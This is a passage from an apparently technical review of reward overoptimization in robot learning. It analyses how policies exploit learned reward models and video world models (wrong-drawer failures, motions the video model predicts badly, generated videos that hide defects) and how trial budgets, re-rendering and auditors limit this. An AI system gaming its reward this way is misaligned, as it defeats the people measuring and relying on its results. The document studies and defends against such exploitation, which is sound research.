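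The benefit carried over to the physical arm, where policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies. Success rates were similar, at 18.3% and 17.5% respectively. The team ran the trials of the re-rendered-reward policies after the others rather than in random order, so a change in the set-up could have affected the comparison. But all three of these policies had fewer wrong-object failures than any of the three Robometer policies.

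### Failures that these repairs miss

Re-rendering hides side effects as well as wrong-object failures. A robot that opens the right drawer and knocks over a vase would get full reward, because the program renders the vase upright before scoring. In the drawer experiment, the share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer, whatever else happened, still rose by 4.7 points, about the same as with the completion signal, which also ignores the upper drawer.

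The method also doesn't correct errors that involve the named object. If the instruction names a nut and the reward model overrates a nut in mid-air, the nut is still in mid-air when the program renders the scene again. Demo2Reward can correct that error but not the wrong-drawer one, so an engineer might need both methods. An instruction such as "clear the table" leaves few unnamed objects to reset.

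Re-rendering requires a program that can move objects and produce a new image, so it works only in simulation, and a policy that learns on a physical robot can't use it directly. The check still works on a physical robot, but it finds only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label. In the drawer data, the category of other failures contained 352 rollouts, with an average score of about 0.18. If five of them had shared an unnoticed trick that scored 0.95, the average would have risen by only about 0.01. Watching the highest-scoring failures, whatever their label, would be an easy way to find such cases.

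Rare failures may not appear at all. If the initial policy makes a certain mistake in 1% of rollouts, there is a 30% chance that 120 trials won't include it.

Training can also produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues compared their reweighting predictions with the results of full fine-tuning for five combinations of policy and reward.

| Starting policy and reward | Predicted change in wrong-object failures | Measured change |
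|---|---|---|
| First layout, Robometer | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| First layout, completion signal | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second layout, Robometer | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second layout, Robometer × success classifier | −5.0 | −0.6 |
| Second layout, success classifier | −5.8 | −1.1 |

In four of the five cases, the rate of wrong-object failures after training was 3 to 5 points higher than predicted, so the predictions were usually too optimistic, even where they got the direction right.

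Repeating the check on a partly trained policy would catch some of these changes. In simulation, another 512 rollouts add about a tenth to a training run. On a physical robot, another 120 labelled trials could take longer than the training, since some of the real-robot runs described earlier needed fewer than 50 episodes.

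## Small real-robot trial budgets as a limit on exploitation

Most physical robots in these studies trained for far fewer episodes than the simulated ones. This might explain why the clearest cases of severe exploitation, in which reward rises while success collapses or never appears, come from simulators. Learned rewards may be no more reliable on physical robots, with training ending before the policy finds the worst errors. If so, severe exploitation will become more likely as physical robots get more trials.

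### Trial budgets and results

| Experiment | Starting policy | Budget of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| RARM, physical robot | Pretrained | 30 to 90 episodes |
| Robometer, physical robot | Pretrained | 10,000 steps in about 45 minutes |
| CriticHack, simulated drawers | Trained on demonstrations | 5,040 episodes, or 1.5 million steps |
| RARM, simulated tasks | Untrained | 1 million steps |

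The CriticHack run has about 150 times as many steps as Robometer's physical run. Robometer's run was long enough for at least 42 episodes, so an episode took about a minute. At that pace, 5,040 episodes would take one robot 84 hours.

Of these experiments, only RARM's compares several budgets on the same physical robot. Yang and colleagues steered a frozen π₀ policy with DSRL and tested it after 30, 60 and 90 training episodes. The table gives the number of successes out of 30 test attempts at each budget.

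| Task | Before training | Success label only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 16, 19, 23 | 17, 18, 20 | 19, 23, 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 9, 15, 20 | 13, 17, 20 | 17, 21, 25 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2 | 5, 12, 14 | 3, 4, 5 | 14, 22, 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 2, 3, 7 | 4, 9, 9 | 4, 12, 25 |

Success never falls as the budget grows, for any task or reward. This could be because 90 episodes are too few for overoptimization to begin, or because the rewards work. The frozen policy could also explain it, because it limits what the robot can do however long training lasts.

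On the hand-over task, after 90 episodes, the robot succeeded 5 times with Robometer's reward and 14 times with a plain success label. Chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result to unreliable progress estimates. They don't report how Robometer's score changed or what the failed attempts looked like, so the policy may have exploited the reward or merely learned little from it.

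### How far selection can move a policy

A simple calculation shows what a given number of trials can do. Suppose a robot makes n attempts with its initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the initial policy's rollouts that score lower than a given rollout. Keeping the best of n multiplies that rollout's probability by n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence from the initial policy is

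∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between scores reduce the divergence, so this is a maximum. It is 2.4 nats for 30 attempts, 3.5 for 90 and 7.5 for 5,040.

Selecting the best of n attempts also can't make any rollout more than n times as likely. The next table shows how often an exploit would be selected if it scored higher than everything else.

| Initial frequency of the exploit | Best of 30 | Best of 90 | Best of 5,040 |
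|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 40% |

A budget of 90 attempts protects well against exploits that the initial policy produces once in a thousand rollouts, but hardly at all against failures as common as opening the wrong drawer in CriticHack.

These figures describe a single choice among finished rollouts and don't limit what repeated gradient updates can achieve. The robot collects each new round of rollouts with the updated policy, so the gains compound. If each round could move the policy to the best-of-10 distribution of the previous round, three rounds would have the same effect as choosing the best of 1,000, or 5.9 nats. A real update can't learn a whole distribution from ten rollouts, but it can combine a good start from one with a good ending from another, which selection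 can't do. The change may also carry over to scenes the robot hasn't tried.

In the measured cases, policies moved much further than selection alone could move them. On CriticHack's second drawer layout, the policies that Luo and colleagues fully fine-tuned had moved about 35 nats per rollout after 1,260 episodes, whereas choosing the best of 1,260 episodes moves a policy by at most 6.1 nats.

But a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation. Wrong-object failures had risen by only 0.7 points in those policies. The selectors that chose among 24 noise sequences moved only about as far as choosing the best of 20 rollouts would, yet wrong-object failures came to dominate their test rollouts. Training them took many more than 20 episodes. Luo and colleagues recorded 4,464 drawer episodes across the five selector runs, almost 900 per run.

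### Finding, reinforcing and noticing an exploit

A small trial budget makes exploits harder to find, but the table above overstates the difficulty when the score rises gradually toward the exploit. If the score increases slightly as the robot's arm covers more of the camera's view, the robot can learn in steps to block the camera completely, even if the initial policy never does. The robot has to find an exploit by luck when the score doesn't rise along the way, as with a nut balanced at one particular angle.

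After a policy finds an exploit, it must still reinforce it. One high-reward rollout among 90 is weak evidence about which of its actions earned the reward, so the optimizer usually needs several examples. But a short run limits the learning of successes in the same way, so a budget large enough for the policy to learn the task is also large enough for it to learn some exploits. DSRL, for example, has taught robots some tasks in fewer than 50 episodes, and nothing in the method makes it slower to reinforce a failure that is equally common and scores equally well.

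Small test budgets also make exploits harder to notice. A failure that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 trials. Luo and colleagues' hardware test, with 40 trials per policy, was too small to show whether a 15-percentage-point rise in wrong-object failures was due to chance. A test would need about 145 trials per policy to detect a difference of that size four times out of five.

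Testing can use as much robot time as training. RARM's physical study took 1,200 test rollouts, compared with 1,080 training rollouts if the three training budgets are stages of the same runs. Despite this many tests, its results count only successes. Physical robots may therefore seem safer from exploitation than they are, partly because the tests could not have revealed an exploit.

### Exploits that need no search

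Over 90 episodes on a real robot, a policy like CriticHack's initial drawer policy would produce about 15 successes and 13 wrong-object failures if learning did not change those rates. The optimizer would receive almost as many examples of this failure as of success, with similar scores.

False positives affected even a single short run on a physical robot. In that run, the dish-rack experiment, most of the attempts that RoboReward marked as successes had failed, although the robot had little time to search for such errors.

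A small trial budget protects a robot mainly against rare exploits, so its risk also depends on its initial policy. Two robots with the same reward and 90 episodes each can face quite different risks if one of them starts out confusing two drawers.

### More robots and more simulation

Training one policy on several robots at once reduces the time needed but not the number of trials. Ten robots running one-minute episodes would complete 5,040 episodes in about eight and a half hours. An exploit that one robot discovers would also spread to the others at the next update, since they share the policy.

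Simulated trials cost less than real ones, so training in simulation can remove this limit. The resulting policy can then transfer exploits to a physical robot that would not have had time to learn them through its own trials. This happened in Luo and colleagues' hardware trials, where the arm ran policies trained entirely in simulation.

A conventional simulator enforces its own physics, which limits how a policy can exploit the reward. An engineer can avoid building a simulator of the scene by training the policy inside a learned video model, like the world model that Guo and colleagues used to generate imagined attempts. Those physical limits then no longer apply during training, and the policy can exploit errors in the generated video as well as errors in the reward. If the video wrongly shows a success, even an accurate reward model will score it as a success.

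### What happened inside a video model

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed this on a physical-robot task. They further train a pretrained video model on successes and near misses, using at most 100 trajectories for a new task. They also add an output that predicts task success from the model's internal features. The policy then trains entirely in generated video, with only the first frame taken from a recording.

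Generating a 220-frame rollout takes about a minute, which is as long as many real rollouts take, but the computer can generate a batch at once and nobody has to reset the scene. Reinforcement learning for one task takes 25 to 35 hours.

One task was to push a cube into a dustpan. In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube, a motion that the video model predicted badly. The team then added real rollouts from this policy to the data, retrained the video model and trained a new policy from the original starting point. The table shows the number of successes in 30 physical attempts.

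| Task | Before training | First video model | Retrained video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Pushing a cube into a dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Successes on the cube task rose from 8 to 12 even in the round with the exploit, although a gain of four could be chance. Here too, the success count alone would not have revealed the exploit. Liu and colleagues describe it from example videos and don't report how often it occurred, so we can't tell from the improvement in the second round how much of the exploitation retraining removed.

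In tests, the video model's success prediction matched the true outcome for 94% of cup trajectories but only 78% of cube trajectories. Including near misses in the training data raised the share of generated videos that showed the correct outcome from 54% to 90% on the physical-robot test. A video model trained mostly on successes tends to show success even when the actions were slightly wrong, an error the policy can easily exploit.

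### When imagined experience makes a policy worse

More imagined trials don't necessarily help. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) compares policies given the same number of rollouts in the actual environment, which is a set of simulated manipulation tasks with altered conditions. Some of the policies also train on imagined rollouts from a learned video model with its own progress score.

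| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Environment rollouts only | 77.2% |
| With imagined rollouts from a frozen video model | 73.3% |
| The same, with trust weighting | 75.1% |
| With imagined rollouts from an updated video model | 76.2% |
| The same, with trust weighting | 79.7% |

Trust weighting estimates how inaccurate the imagined rollouts are. When the estimated error is high, it uses fewer and shorter rollouts and gives the least reliable segments less influence on the policy. Without trust weighting, imagined rollouts lowered success whether or not the team kept the video model up to date.

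Shorter rollouts help because prediction errors add up. Let δ_j be the difference between the j-th imagined image and the image that the same actions would really produce. If the progress score changes by at most L for each unit of difference, then over h steps the error in the discounted total score is at most

L · (δ₁ + γδ₂ + … + γ^(h−1)δ_h)

The method has to estimate these differences without access to the real outcome. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual errors two to four policy calls into an imagined rollout, and 0.64 for the third and fourth calls alone. They are less reliable further into a rollout, where the errors can accumulate most. The success rates don't show why the unweighted rollouts did harm. The policy may have learned to exploit errors in the video model, or inaccurate images may have taught it the wrong response.

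### Auditing imagined rewards

In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what happens when scores for imagined outcomes guide a choice. For each of 384 simulated scenes, they used an existing action sequence and four alternatives, all less than half a second long. A video model generated the outcome of each sequence, and a reward model scored the video. The simulator had also executed every sequence, which gave a separate measure of quality.

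In 310 scenes, one of the alternatives got the highest imagined score. In 219 of these (71%), that alternative was worse than the existing sequence when executed. Choosing among five options is very weak optimization, at most 0.8 nats for five draws from the same policy. The scores may still have been useful. Some of the existing sequences came from demonstrations and may have been hard to beat, and average quality rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the improvements were larger than the losses.

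Much of the error came from the generated video. A reward model given recordings of the actual executions chose the best sequence in 51% of scenes, compared with 33% when given generated video and 30% when given only the starting image, instruction and actions.

Kong and colleagues then trained a second network, an auditor, on cases where the predicted score was high but the execution was poor. Their method replaces the existing sequence only if the alternative's predicted advantage is large enough and the auditor predicts low risk.

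| Rule for accepting an alternative | Replacements | Worse when executed | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 | 0 | 73.25% |
| Highest imagined score | 310 | 219 | 74.23% |
| Also requires a clear advantage | 186 | 121 | 74.78% |
| Also requires low audit risk | 111 | 59 | 76.25% |

The success rates are for policies trained to copy sequences chosen in the same way from separate training scenes. The audit helped, but 53% of the accepted replacements were still worse than what they replaced. These policies learned from recordings of actual executions, so a false imagined success could only affect which recording they copied. Reinforcement learning inside the video model would reward the false success itself, and nobody has tested this auditor in that setting.

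Training can also make the video model show failures less accurately. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used reinforcement learning to raise the scores of generated robot videos. They found high-scoring videos that hid defects behind blur or obstructions, showed hardly any movement, simplified the background or broke physical laws. Two standard video rewards gave positive scores to all 60 test clips that showed either a failure or too little to judge. A policy that practises in such a video model could learn from attempts whose failures the video hides.

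### An experiment with a growing budget

A direct test of the trial-budget explanation would vary only the number of training episodes, with the same robot, initial policy and frozen reward throughout. Robometer would be a good choice of reward, and opening a drawer in a cabinet with two similar ones would be a good task, because simulation has already shown which failure to expect. A switch on the requested drawer could measure success independently, and a person could label the wrong-object failures. Other runs trained on the switch's signal would show how the failures change without the learned reward.

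Suppose each of two rewards gets three training runs of 1,000 episodes, with tests after 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 episodes. At a minute per episode, training would take 100 hours. Testing each of the six policies 40 times at every budget, plus 120 trials of the initial policy, would add 18 hours. Four robots could finish in about 30 hours, not counting repairs.

If success rises and then falls while Robometer's score keeps climbing, small-budget runs have been ending before overoptimization appears. If wrong-object failures are already more common after 30 or 100 episodes than in the runs trained on the switch, a small budget does little to prevent failures the robot already makes. If neither happens by 1,000 episodes, the frozen policy may be limiting exploitation, and repeating the runs with full fine-tuning would test that.
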